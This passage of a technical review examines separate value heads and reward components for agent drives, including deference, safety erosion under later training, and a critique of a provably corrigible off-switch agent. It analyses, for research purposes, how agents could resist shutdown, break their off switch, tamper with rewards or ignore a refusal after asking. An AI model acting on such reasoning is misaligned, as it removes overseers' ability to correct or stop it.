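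The modular agent still did better, reaching stable levels sooner and needing almost no deliberate exploration. The single network improved when it spent longer making random moves at the start, but the modular agent matched the best single networks with just one random step. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one need also makes the agent explore in ways that help with the others. When thirst takes the agent to water, for example, the food network learns about a place where hunger alone would not have taken the agent.

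Halfway through another test, the team fixed one internal level at 20, far above any level the agents had experienced. The modular agent kept its other three levels near their set points, while the single-network agent got worse at controlling them and did not clearly recover.

The journal version, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), covers more kinds of environments. Modular agents coped well when their environment changed and kept meeting their needs as the number of needs grew. The paper attributes this to their built-in exploration and to more efficient representations, since each network can represent mainly what matters for one need.

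### A difference in the rewards

The 2022 test with the fixed level is weaker evidence for separate networks than it appears, because the two agents did not have the same total reward. The single network's reward was the reduction in

D = √[(5 − h₁)⁴ + (5 − h₂)⁴ + (5 − h₃)⁴ + (5 − h₄)⁴]

which is not the sum of the four squared distances. Suppose all four levels are 1 point below their set points, so D = √4 = 2. Fully meeting one need reduces D to √3, for a reward of 0.27. Now fix the fourth level at 20, which is 15 points from its set point. Its term alone is 15⁴ = 50,625, so meeting the same need reduces D only from √50,628 to √50,627, for a reward of about 0.002. The matching network in the modular agent receives a reward of 1 in both cases.

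The fixed level therefore shrinks the single network's reward for its other needs more than a hundredfold. This could account for much of its trouble, and a merged critic trained on the sum of the four modular rewards would have avoided it. To isolate the benefit of separate networks, researchers would need to compare them with such a critic.

The same arithmetic makes it risky to combine deference with other drives in a formula like this. A task far behind schedule could make the reward for asking permission almost disappear, even though nobody had changed the deference drive.

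Set points would cause a different problem for deference. A drive with a set point, like hunger, weakens once it is satisfied, so an agent that had just asked for several approvals would have less reason to ask for the next one. Deference should instead depend on whether the agent needs to consult a person now.

In *Reward Bases*, each value function predicts the unscaled amount of one kind of reward, and the model multiplies that prediction by the current need only when it combines the values. A sudden shortage of salt therefore changes the value of salty food immediately. In a closely related model, the need scales the reward during learning, so the values need further learning to adjust after a change.

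### Separate targets, separate weights or better exploration

An agent with a network for each drive differs from an agent with one merged network in several ways at once. Each drive has its own learning target and weights, and the agent may also gather different experience.

The curiosity results suggest that separate targets alone do not guarantee an improvement, since two heads did no better than one when the rewards had the same discount and ending. In Van Seijen and colleagues' fruit experiment, however, ten targets on a shared hidden layer clearly beat one. Whether separate targets help probably depends on how much information the separate rewards give the critic about the structure of the task. A second head can also improve the features available to the first. *When should agents explore?* (2021) describes an agent with a curiosity head on a largely shared network, and warns that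 comparing it with an agent without that head could be misleading, because the head may act as an extra learning target.

The case for separate weights rests mainly on Agent57. The coin room shows interference inside a joint network, but that network had only one output. Badia and colleagues did not report a version with two heads on one trunk, which would have had separate targets but shared weights. Their two networks also had about twice as many weights as the joint one. In a size-matched comparison involving discounts, Che and colleagues found that separate networks had a much smaller advantage over heads on one trunk. Much of Agent57's gain may therefore have come from keeping the two predictions apart, which separate heads can also do.

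Better exploration is a good explanation for the modular network's advantage in Dulberg and colleagues' stable world, since longer random exploration helped the single network and made little difference to the modular one. In changing worlds, having several learners may help regardless of what each one is for. *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025) describes ensembles of value functions, trained for the same task on different samples of experience, as a promising way to adapt without forgetting. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* reports better learning from agents whose modules had different functions instead of different drives. A useful control for the experiment on bodily needs would be four small networks that all learn from the total reward. If they coped with change as well as the modular network did, the separate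 drives would not be the cause of its advantage.

If separate targets are enough, a deference head on a shared trunk may be adequate, but if separate weights matter, deference needs its own network. Exploration is a less welcome benefit here, because a deference network would learn about disobedience when other drives led the agent to disobey, which is useful in a simulator but dangerous around people.

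### The price of a network per drive

Agent57 had to train two full networks and run both to choose each move. With ten drives, the same design would need ten networks. Using two was practical in Atari, where one graphics processor did all the network training while 256 copies of the agent played the games. For a large language model with three drives, the design would roughly triple the computation for every decision.

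Dulberg and colleagues kept the total number of weights down by making each network smaller. That works when a need depends on a few numbers, such as the amount of food nearby. A deference network may have to process a long conversation to detect that a person has withdrawn permission, and a network with a quarter of the weights could fail to detect this.

Separate networks also lose the benefit of shared learning. Badia and colleagues note that practicing curious policies can help train a shared network even before the agent has scored any points. Agent57 kept part of this benefit because all 32 policies shared the weights within each network, but its score network could no longer learn features from predicting curiosity rewards. This did no clear harm in the ten hard games. A deference network could lose more, since people may only rarely correct an agent or shut it down, which would leave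 the network few rewards to learn from.

Designers could start every network as a copy of the same trained model, so that the deference network would not have to learn language or vision from scratch. The copies would diverge as each learned from its own reward. If the task network later learned to use a new tool, the deference network might not recognize when using it required permission, and would need its own training on such cases.

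## Robots, image generators and language models with many critics and one policy

Giving deference its own value network can keep its value estimates accurate, but those estimates alone don't determine how the agent acts if every drive trains the same policy. Researchers have built robots, image generators and language models this way, scoring behavior separately for each reward and then using all the scores to train one policy. Almost none of these rewards concern deference. The closest evidence comes from language models. Several teams have measured whether further training weakens a model's refusal of harmful requests, and OpenAI has trained a model for corrigibility, meaning openness to correction and redirection.

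### One advantage for each reward

Robotics researchers often train policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO uses its critic as a baseline, and an action's advantage is how much better or worse it turned out than the critic expected. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* adapts PPO so that each reward has its own value head and its own advantage:

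1. Each head finds its own temporal-difference error at every step.
2. The head's advantage for an action is the sum of that error and the ones that follow, with later errors counting for less.
3. The method centers each head's advantages on zero and divides them all by the same number. The total then has a standard spread, while the rewards keep their relative sizes.
4. Each head's advantages give a separate gradient for the weights of the policy.
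5. If two gradients conflict, the method removes the part of the lower-priority gradient that opposes the higher-priority one.
6. The method adds up the gradients and updates the policy.

SAC-D corrected conflicts inside the critic, whereas step 5 corrects them in the policy. The correction is a projection:

g_low ← g_low − [(g_low · g_high) / ‖g_high‖²] g_high

Suppose the policy has only two weights, and take the two steps from the earlier example of a shared trunk. The step (−1, 2) would help deference most, and (6, −3) would help the task most. Their inner product is −12. If the task has priority, its step stays the same and the deference step becomes

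(−1, 2) + (12/45) × (6, −3) = (0.6, 1.2)

The new deference step is at a right angle to the task step, so the two no longer conflict. If deference has priority, the task step becomes (3.6, 1.8) instead, as in the earlier example.

The table shows the effect on each drive when the policy moves by the sum of the two steps. Each effect is the inner product of the combined step with that drive's original step, so a negative number means the policy gets worse for that drive.

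| Rule | Combined step | Effect on task | Effect on deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the steps unchanged | (5, −1) | 33 | −7 |
| Task has priority | (6.6, −1.8) | 45 | −10.2 |
| Deference has priority | (2.6, 3.8) | 4.2 | 5 |

The published method gives task rewards priority over "regularisers", such as penalties for using too much torque or pushing a joint to its limit. A penalty for ignoring a stop request could easily be classed as a regulariser. In the example, this would weaken deference more than applying no correction. Reversing the order protects deference and still lets the task improve, though much more slowly.

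### What the projection added

The method's developers compared it with ordinary PPO on 13 standard simulated tasks and two custom ones, in which a humanoid robot had to run or throw while meeting extra style goals. They also tested simpler versions of the method. The figures are average changes in reward relative to PPO, calculated as the difference between the two scores divided by their mean.

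| Version | Standard tasks | Custom tasks | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate heads only | 2.1% | −12.0% | 0.2% |
| Heads and projection, all rewards equal | 4.8% | −17.3% | 1.9% |
| Heads and projection, task has priority | 4.6% | 41.2% | 9.5% |

Separate heads alone achieved almost nothing. This would be expected from the identity for summed values, because the separate advantages add up to roughly a merged critic's advantage. Heads can still help when they correct a large error in the baseline. When Liu and colleagues gave the critic of a simulated walking robot information about which terrain the robot was on, the robot's return on new terrain rose from 90.7 to 155.6 with one design and 190.4 with another.

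The priority order made no real difference on the standard tasks but a large one on both custom tasks. When all rewards were treated equally, the method did 30.5% better than PPO at running and 65.0% worse at throwing. When the task reward came first, it did 79.7% better at running and 2.6% better at throwing. On the standard tasks, the method helped most where more pairs of rewards conflicted. It did better on 10 of the 13, but the difference was statistically significant on only four, and it did significantly worse on one. It also lengthened training by up to 54%.

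Even with deference first, the projection protects only the behavior that the current batch of experience covers. If nobody asks the robot to stop during a batch, the deference gradient contains no information about stop requests. The task gradient can then change how the robot responds to them, and the method won't detect a conflict. Designers could reduce this risk by including some stop requests in every batch.

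### Three rewards for one image generator

Separate heads made a clearer difference in an image generator. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until it has produced an image that fits a written prompt. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) treated each step as an action and based the reward on the finished image. Their critic began as a copy of the generator and learned to predict the final reward from a half-finished image.

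The researchers trained one image generator on three equally weighted rewards. One measured how well the image matched the prompt, another predicted human preferences, and the third checked whether the image contained the requested objects in the right arrangement. They compared a critic with a separate head for each reward against one with a single head. Both used a shared diffusion backbone as the trunk.

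| | Match to prompt (CLIP) | Human preference (HPSv2.1) | Objects and arrangement (GenEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2250 | 0.1727 | 0.1558 |
| Single head | 0.2804 | 0.3138 | 0.4238 |
| Separate heads | 0.2896 | 0.3441 | 0.4986 |

Separate heads produced better images on all three measures, with the largest gain, about 18%, on GenEval. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the rewards differing in scale and depending on different features of the image, which makes them hard to track with one output. The comparison gives a single score for each reward, without a range across runs, so the smaller differences are less certain.

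The experiments also show that one reward can restrain another for a limited time. A generator trained on GenEval alone soon learned to draw the right objects with little or no background. Adding the human-preference reward restored the backgrounds, but Liang and colleagues found that the shortcuts could still dominate after long enough training, so they recommend stopping early. A deference reward might also restrain a task reward only temporarily.

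Their critic can also steer the generator after training. At each step of drawing an image, the generator moves slightly in the direction that would raise the critic's predicted reward. With the older of two generators, this steering gave better human-preference scores than drawing several images and keeping the best. With the newer one, it did worse than keeping the best of several images but still improved on the unsteered generator.

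### Separate models for helpfulness and safety

Developers of language models began by separating rewards rather than values. A reward model is a network that scores a finished response, and it is usually trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. A critic predicts the eventual score while the response is still incomplete.

Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2, its 2023 chat model, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because a response that is good by one standard can be bad by the other. The safety score became the reward if the prompt belonged to a set meant to provoke unsafe answers, or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise the reward was the helpfulness score. On an ordinary prompt, a response that scored 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety would get a reward of 0.1. If its safety score were 0.2, the reward would be 0.9. This rule works much like a veto,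 but it applies to the reward during training, and the finished chat model doesn't use either score when it answers.

Safe RLHF, which researchers at Peking University introduced in 2023, has a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. It also has a critic for each. The policy learns to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit. Training combines the reward advantage A_R and the cost advantage A_C into one number:

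A = (A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ)

The multiplier λ rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. Suppose a response has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 1. If λ is 1, the combined advantage is 0.5, so the response becomes more likely. If too many harmful responses push λ up to 4, the combined advantage is −0.4 and the same response becomes less likely.

This adjustment would help with one cause of erosion. If task rewards grew and the agent began to ignore people, λ would rise until deference mattered again. But the limit applies to an average, so a model could meet it by behaving well in most conversations and badly in a few. Both systems also address harmful content, so a model that learned to refuse to write malware might still resist being shut down.

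### Putting rewards on the same scale

Many newer methods have no critic at all. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If there are several rewards, the simplest approach is to add them up first, which lets the reward with the widest range dominate. GDPO, a variant from 2026, normalizes each reward before adding. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, a different team from the one behind the image generator, describe the calculation and test it:

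Aₖ = (rₖ − group mean of rₖ) / (group standard deviation of rₖ)

GDPO adds these advantages together and then normalizes the total in the same way. Suppose a model gives four responses, two of which defer to the user:

| Response | Task reward | Deference reward | Advantage if summed first | Advantage if normalized first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | −1.35 | −0.74 |
| B | 20 | 1 | −0.42 | 1.20 |
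| C | 30 | 0 | 0.42 | −1.20 |
| D | 40 | 0 | 1.35 | 0.74 |

With a plain sum, deference hardly matters and both deferential responses become less likely. With normalization, B gains the most. Multiplying every task reward by 10 would leave the last column unchanged, so a task drive could not gain influence just because its rewards had grown. But response D, which does not defer, still becomes more likely because its task reward is high enough to compensate.

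Normalization has drawbacks for deference too. Designers can't make deference count for more by giving it larger rewards, so they need to add a weight after normalization. The robot method divides all its advantages by one shared number to keep such differences in scale. Normalization also magnifies trivial differences. If two responses have deference scores of 0.50 and two have 0.51, their normalized scores are −1 and 1, the same as if two had deferred completely and two not at all.

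### Mixing policies instead of rewards

Liang and colleagues argue that normalization doesn't solve the main problem, because the rewards still compete within a single policy update. Their method, PRISM, trains a policy for each reward and another that represents failures of any kind. The policies share one language model, but each has its own short learned prefix, a set of numbers that the model receives along with the user's request.

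The policies remain separate when the model writes. For every possible next word, or piece of a word, each policy gives a score called a logit, with higher logits meaning higher probability. PRISM combines the logits before choosing:

z = α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + … + αₙzₙ − γz⁻

Here z⁻ comes from the failure policy, γ is its weight rather than a discount, and the weights satisfy α₁ + … + αₙ − γ = 1. Suppose an agent's next word is either "proceed" or "ask":

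| | Proceed | Ask |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy | 3 | 1 |
| Deference policy | 0 | 4 |
| Failure policy | 2 | 0 |
| Mixture with weights 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Mixture with weights 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

The agent proceeds about 55% of the time with the first set of weights and asks about 73% of the time with the second, without retraining. In a test of calling software tools, raising the weight on correctness, format or length produced the most correct, best-formatted or longest output, respectively.

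Liang and colleagues also trained a small model for helpfulness and safety and scored its responses to three sets of prompts. The scores below are for helpfulness and harmlessness, in that order.

| Method | Alpaca | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the summed rewards | 3.03, 3.49 | 3.03, 4.03 | 4.79, 6.34 |
| GDPO | 2.95, 3.44 | 3.03, 4.02 | 4.79, 6.33 |
| PRISM | 3.17, 3.65 | 3.14, 4.15 | 4.86, 6.36 |

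Normalizing the rewards made almost no difference here, and PRISM's advantage was consistent but small. On science questions, its lead over the best alternative ranged from 17.8 points with one 1.5-billion-parameter model to 0.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter one, so it is hard to predict how much the method would help a much larger model.

PRISM would let an operator keep a deference policy and change its weight at any time, which is close to what Byrnes wanted from value heads. But a logit shows how strongly a policy favors the next word and doesn't predict how much deference reward will follow. The separation is also incomplete. Every policy except the failure policy changes the shared model during training, so learning a task could still alter what the deference prefix does. The computation per word grows with the number of policies, although the model can run them in parallel.

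### What remains when training ends

Developers usually deploy only the policy, without the critics or reward models, though PRISM and the steered image generator are exceptions. A supervisor then can't read a deference value when the model makes a decision, or raise the weight on deference. Whatever the model learned from the deference reward is spread through the same parameters as everything else it learned.

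Developers could keep a reward model running to check the policy's responses, and this need not be slow. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built one that gives separate scores for accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to context. They first trained a language model to predict people's preferences, then froze it and trained a linear head for each of the five scores. The smaller version took about a quarter of a second per response on two older graphics processors. Because the shared layers were frozen, training one head could not affect another. A deference head built this way would avoid gradient conflict, but it could use only the features that the frozen model already had.

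### Whether the heads measure different things

Separate scores are useful only if they differ. Responses that are good in one way tend to be good in others, and *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) assumes in its theory that a model's detailed scores generally rise with people's overall preference. A deference head that mostly tracks general quality would score a well-written report highly even if the agent had skipped an approval step.

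Wang and colleagues tested their heads by damaging 200 good responses in one respect at a time. Each kind of damage lowered the matching score more than the others, so the heads do distinguish the five qualities, though sometimes only slightly. On a scale from 1 to 5, making a response less clear lowered its clarity score by 0.929 points and its compliance score by 0.858. A reader who saw both scores fall would not know which fault was responsible. Adding factual errors lowered the accuracy score by only 0.153.

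In a second test, they removed from each score the part that the other four could predict, and did the same for the ratings that the heads had learned from. What remained of each score still correlated most strongly with what remained of its own rating, at 0.59 to 0.79, so each head had learned something specific. The original scores may still have been strongly related, because the test removed what they had in common.

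Heads can also fail to separate qualities in harder subjects. *RM-Bench* (2024) examined Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a large model that scored correctness and verbosity separately. In mathematics and coding, its scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. Newer reward models may do better, but this result is a reason to test a deference head on cases where failing to defer is hard to notice, such as an agent that asks for approval after acting.

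### Whether later training weakens safety

The policy has no separate deference value to consult, so its behavior depends on how later training changes its weights. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took models that refused nearly all harmful requests and trained them on 100 harmless examples. Some then answered as many as 85.7% of the harmful requests. The training damaged safety far more than knowledge, since accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%.

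Guo and colleagues selected training examples whose gradients conflicted strongly with safety, examples with little conflict, and random examples. All three sets weakened safety to a similar degree, so gradient conflict did not explain the damage. The researchers attribute the fragility to curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. In one part of the model's last layer, the curvature for refusals rose 11.2-fold during the harmless training, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions.

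A simple example shows why this could make a projection fail. Suppose the safety error is cx², where x is how far one weight has moved from its best value and c sets the curvature. At x = 0 the safety gradient is zero, so no task gradient can conflict with it. Moving the weight by 0.1 adds an error of 0.01 if c is 1, and 0.112 if c is 11.2. A well-trained deference drive would also have almost no gradient, so a projection could fail to remove an update that damages it.

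The models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. When Guo and colleagues translated each layer's state into likely next words, refusal words still grew stronger through the later layers, but compliance words grew earlier and became stronger. Starting the response with a fixed refusal phrase halved the rate of harmful answers without changing the weights. A deference head that read from the middle layers might therefore still detect when the model should defer, even after the model had stopped deferring.

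Other training has had milder effects. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025), researchers at Duke University and Amazon used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Reasoning improved, and safety held steady or improved on five benchmarks. Part of the reason may be that the training kept the new policy close to the old one, which is the case their theory covers. In *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), harmless training made one model more cautious. It then refused every harmful request in the test, but its score for refusing safe ones rose from 2.8 to 15.6.

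OpenAI's experiment is the most relevant to deference. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded 15 traits, including corrigibility. The resulting model outperformed one with the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 independent evaluations and did significantly worse on three. The team then trained both models to give bad medical advice, and the one rewarded for the traits kept more of its good behavior. The team has not yet isolated the cause.

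Shared weights were an advantage in this experiment. A version that received the extra rewards only in conversations about health also improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. For example, it scored 0.400 for not cheating on impossible coding problems, while the comparison model scored 0.136. Isolating deference completely from the rest of an agent could prevent this kind of transfer.

### Whether safety has its own place in the model

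If safety depended on its own set of features, developers could protect those features and train everything else freely. Some evidence suggests that it does. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that different safety examples push a model's weights in nearly the same few directions, which would explain why training on a single example can restore lost refusals. Guo and colleagues also found that a single direction accounted for 49% of the curvature they measured for safety, compared with 27% for science questions.

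Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a protected region in five Llama and Qwen models and did not find one. They identified the directions in which safety training had changed the weights most. Later changes along those directions had unusually large effects, but they increased mathematical skill after training on mathematics and harmfulness after training on harmful answers. They then trained models on 80% mathematics and 20% harmful material and removed the part of the change along the safety directions. Harmfulness fell, but no faster than when they removed random directions, and the loss of mathematical skill was greater.

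They also compared the models' internal activity on different prompts. The activity on one set of harmful prompts sometimes resembled the activity on mathematics problems at least as much as it resembled the activity on another set of harmful prompts.

These findings are compatible, because safety can depend on very few directions that the task also needs. Suppose safety depends only on the first of two weights, and the step that most helps the task is (1, 1). Removing the part that affects safety leaves (0, 1), which protects safety but gives the task only half the benefit. Ponkshe and colleagues tested only linear directions, so a nonlinear way to separate safety from other skills could still exist. Developers who can't find one could let training change the shared layers and test each change for harm before keeping it, as Balogh's agent does.

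## Nayebi's agent that ranks deference above its task

When one policy is trained on many rewards, nobody can be sure which it will favor when they conflict. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) tries to settle this in advance. Nayebi, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, defines five utilities, weights them so that deference outranks the task, and proves that an agent that optimizes them perfectly will ask permission and leave its off switch alone. Unlike most of the earlier experiments, these theorems are about deference itself. However, they describe an ideal agent, and Nayebi doesn't train any agents in the paper.

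### The off-switch game

The setting is the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell introduced in 2017. An assistant considering an action can disable its off switch and act, shut itself down, or propose the action and wait for a human to allow it or press the switch.

Suppose the assistant wants whatever the human wants, and thinks the action is equally likely to be worth 4 or −2 to the human. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and shutting down is worth 0. If the human knows which case is true and answers correctly, waiting for the answer is worth 2 on average, because the human blocks the bad case. The assistant therefore has a reason of its own to keep the switch working.

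*The Veto Variable* (2026) explains why that reason is fragile. An assistant that is certain the action is worth 4 gains nothing by asking. In the example, the assistant also does better by acting without asking if it expects the human to answer wrongly more than a third of the time. And if it can learn what the human wants in some other way, it may disable the switch and do that before deciding. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers every combination of beliefs and human error, and shows that the assistant's choice depends on only five statistics.

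Nayebi uses a later version of the game, in which the assistant and the human each see only part of the situation. Nayebi also rewards the assistant for waiting, so its deference no longer depends on doubt about what people want. For this reason, *The Oversight Game* (2025) presents the framework as an alternative to the original approach.

Nayebi's agent is meant to meet five requirements that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. It should shut down when asked, never prevent its shutdown, never cause it, build only successors that also accept shutdown, and otherwise pursue its task.

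### Five utilities and their weights

Nayebi calls the utilities "heads", but each one scores a single round of the game, so it is a reward component. A value head would predict the sum of those scores over future rounds. The weights below are an invented example.

| Utility | Score in one round | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or shutting itself down | 11 |
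| Switch access | 0 if the off switch is as likely to work as before, down to −1 if not | 8 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if everything the assistant tells the human is true, otherwise −1 | 6 |
| Low impact | 0 if the assistant changes nothing on a list of measures, down to −1 | 5 |
| Task | between −B and B | 1 |

The low-impact utility compares what happens with what would have happened if the assistant had done nothing in that round. The comparison can include whether people could still turn the assistant off and whether the assistant's utilities and weights are unchanged. This utility also has to penalize true but misleading statements, which the truthfulness utility allows.

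The assistant maximizes the weighted sum of all five. Nayebi's conditions on the weights, α₁ to α₅, require three margins to be positive:

Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

Δ₃ = |c_min|α₄ − 2Bα₅

Here c_min is the mildest low-impact penalty other than zero. Each margin comes from a worst-case comparison. With B = 1 and c_min = −0.5, the example weights give:

| Choice | Lead of the safe option | Most that lower utilities can take back | Margin |
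|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, or act without approval | 22 | 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 | 3 |
| Tell the truth, or lie | 12 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 5 |
| No impact, or the mildest impact | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

Waiting raises the deference score from −1 to 1, which adds 22 points. Even if waiting also meant lying, having the greatest possible impact and failing completely at the task, it would still score 3 points higher than not waiting. The weight on switch access doesn't affect any margin, because waiting never damages the switch.

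These gaps act like a lexicographic priority only while the task utility stays within its bound. If B rises to 2 and the weights stay the same, the margins become 1, 3 and −1.5. The assistant would still wait and tell the truth, but it could gain up to 4 points on its task by choosing a message whose impact subtracts 2.5. The theorem requires all three margins to be positive, so its guarantee no longer holds. Halving the task weight would restore it, but someone would first have to notice that the scale had changed, as van Seijen and colleagues did when ghost values dominated their Ms. Pac-Man agent.

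The third condition is also hard to meet when impacts can be small. If the smallest penalty is 0.005 instead of 0.5, the low-impact weight has to exceed 400 times the task weight, and the weights above it have to grow too. Nayebi suggests rounding impacts up to fixed steps, so that even the smallest impact counts as a full step.

A true lexicographic utility needs no such calibration. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) represents some of the requirements for shutdown as a list of two utilities that the agent compares in order. But when the agent has to learn its utilities, two options will almost never have exactly equal deference scores, so an error in the fourth decimal place could settle every choice and leave the task with no influence. Finite weights reduce this problem because a tiny difference in deference is worth only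 a tiny number of points. A veto is another alternative to weights, and Balogh's agent in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) keeps the off switch outside its learned care function.

### Whether separation does the work

Nayebi motivates the five utilities with an impossibility result for agents that maximize the discounted sum of a single reward. It concerns environments with three special features:

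- Shutting down brings a reward of 0 forever.
- A tampering action replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward.
- Some catastrophic states bring positive reward.

An agent that expects positive reward will avoid shutting down and will tamper whenever it can. It will take a catastrophic route if that is the only way to reach a very large reward. Nayebi concludes that no scalar reward can meet all five requirements across all such environments.

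Yet the weighted sum of the five utilities is a scalar reward. Nayebi acknowledges that the utilities are "linearly combined", but argues that the weight gaps avoid the impossibility result. The gaps would not avoid it if the same tampering action were available. With the example weights, the assistant can earn at most 11 + 6 + 1 = 18 points per round, so tampering could give it 37. At a discount of 0.9, this adds 9 × (37 − 18) = 171 points over later rounds. The assistant would lose at most 49 points in the round when it tampers, since the total cannot fall below −31, so it would tamper.

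The impossibility result therefore rules out any scalar reward, weighted or not, when tampering yields more reward than honest work ever could. The positive theorem holds because its game has no such reward for tampering. A true lexicographic agent would be just as vulnerable to tampering if it could raise the agent's deference score.

The theorem depends on what the five utilities reward and on the bound on the task utility. Adding the utilities together before training leaves the best policy unchanged, as with summed value heads. If designers remove the deference utility and keep the other four separate, the assistant has no direct reason to wait. If they let the task utility grow without limit, it eventually outweighs everything else. In a January 2026 talk, Nayebi similarly objected that in earlier proposals an unrestricted task reward can outweigh any finite penalty for resisting shutdown.

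Keeping the utilities separate gives supervisors a simple way to detect faults. An ideal agent scores 1, 0, 1 and 0 on the first four utilities in every round, so any other scores mean that the agent has misbehaved or that a utility is wrong. The proof assumes that the agent can always send a truthful message with no impact. Without such a message, even an ideal agent would fail this check.

### Asking about everything

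The ideal assistant asks for approval before every action. In the version with many rounds, even doing nothing can require approval. A coding agent that takes 1,000 steps would have to ask 1,000 times, and a supervisor might soon approve requests without reading them.

Nayebi proves that ranking deference above the task need not help anyone. In the proof's example, an action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the human approves everything, so the outcome is −2 even though the assistant behaves perfectly. To guarantee that people benefit on balance, Nayebi has to assume that the human always presses the switch when shutting down is the better choice, and that shutting down at the start does no harm on average.

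The deference utility also rewards the agent for asking the human, not for obeying the answer. The rules of the game enforce the answer, so the assistant can't go ahead after hearing "no". A real agent could ignore the answer and still collect its reward for asking. Designers would have to enforce the answer outside the agent or reward compliance separately.

### What happens when the utilities are learned

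A real agent would have to learn the utilities, and it would not plan perfectly. Nayebi shows that the probability of acting without approval, lying or having an avoidable impact in a single round is at most

ε(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

where ε is the planning error plus four times the error in the learned total. With margins of 3, 5 and 0.5, the bracket comes to about 2.53, so a total error of 0.01 limits the probability of failure to about 2.5%. The thinnest margin accounts for most of this. At a total error of 0.4, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. A drift of 0.1 in the learned total is enough to reach that point, even though the total can range from −31 to 18.

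The abstract of Nayebi's paper describes utilities learned to a certain mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem in the workshop version, published in February 2026, limits the largest error in any possible situation. If the learned total is off by 10 points in one situation out of 100,000 and exact in all the others, its mean-squared error is only 0.001, but its worst-case error is 10, far above the theorem's limit. Ordinary training reduces average error, and MacGlashan and colleagues' results suggest that the largest errors may occur in rare events such as shutdown.

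The theorem limits only the error in the total, so it would apply equally to a single merged model of the reward. If the utilities shared a trunk and training on the task changed the features behind the deference utility, the damage would count as error, but the theorem would not prevent it or limit how fast it grew.

In the first version of the paper, from July 2025, Nayebi suggested proxies for the utilities in a language model. Deference would be the probability the model assigns to a token that stops its output, truthfulness would be measured by checking statements against retrieved documents, and the task utility would be an ordinary reward model's score. These are plausible starting points, but a model that readily stops writing may still resist being switched off. The first version called the framework "implementable", while the workshop version describes it as a formal solution that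 is not ready to use in current language models.

### Why the guarantee needs a very short horizon

Over several rounds, the assistant maximizes the discounted sum of its weighted totals. An action that loses points now could then pay off later. To rule this out, the multi-round theorem requires every margin to exceed

ε₀ = 2B_max γ/(1 − γ)

where B_max = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. This is the most that one changed action could alter the total of all later rounds. The workshop version does not give the largest discount that satisfies the requirement, but a limit follows from its definitions:

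1. The third margin, |c_min|α₄ − 2Bα₅, is smaller than α₄, because |c_min| is at most 1.
2. The first three weights are all larger than α₄, so B_max is more than 4α₄.
3. This makes ε₀ larger than 8α₄γ/(1 − γ).
4. The third margin can exceed ε₀ only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, which means that γ is less than 1/9.

At a discount of 1/9, a reward two rounds away counts for about 1% of its value. The example weights have a smallest margin of 0.5 and a B_max of 31, so they meet the requirement only if the discount is below 0.008, which is much lower than 1/9.

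The proof in the July 2025 version gives a higher limit of up to 1/3 by raising the fourth weight. But that weight has to stay below the first three, so they must rise too, and B_max grows faster than the proof allows for. For larger discounts, the proof relies on clipping rewards instead. Clipping the task reward can't help, because the limit of 1/9 applies even if the task reward is zero.

The requirement is sufficient but not necessary, so an agent with a longer horizon might still defer, but the deference utility itself gives it a reason to resist shutdown. The assistant earns 11 points in every round it asks and 0 when it makes no move, which would include every round after a shutdown. At a discount of 0.9, a shutdown would therefore lose it 11 × 9 = 99 points of future deference reward. Disabling the switch loses it at most 22 + 8 + 5 = 35 points, and only once, because later rounds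 are compared with doing nothing in those rounds. Leaving the task aside, an assistant that expects the human to shut it down would do better to break the switch and then keep asking for permission.

As with the agent that stalls to earn more approvals, designers could avoid this by continuing to give the deference reward after shutdown. They could also have the agent judge the four safety utilities one round at a time and look ahead only for its task, but that agent would differ from the one in the theorem.

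Errors also add up quickly over several rounds, because the bound on failure is proportional to the error times a factor that grows by 1/γ with each round. With a discount factor γ of 1/9, that factor exceeds 400 million after ten rounds. The multi-round guarantee of net benefit to people is weaker still. It holds only if the task reaches its highest possible value in every round and all errors are zero.

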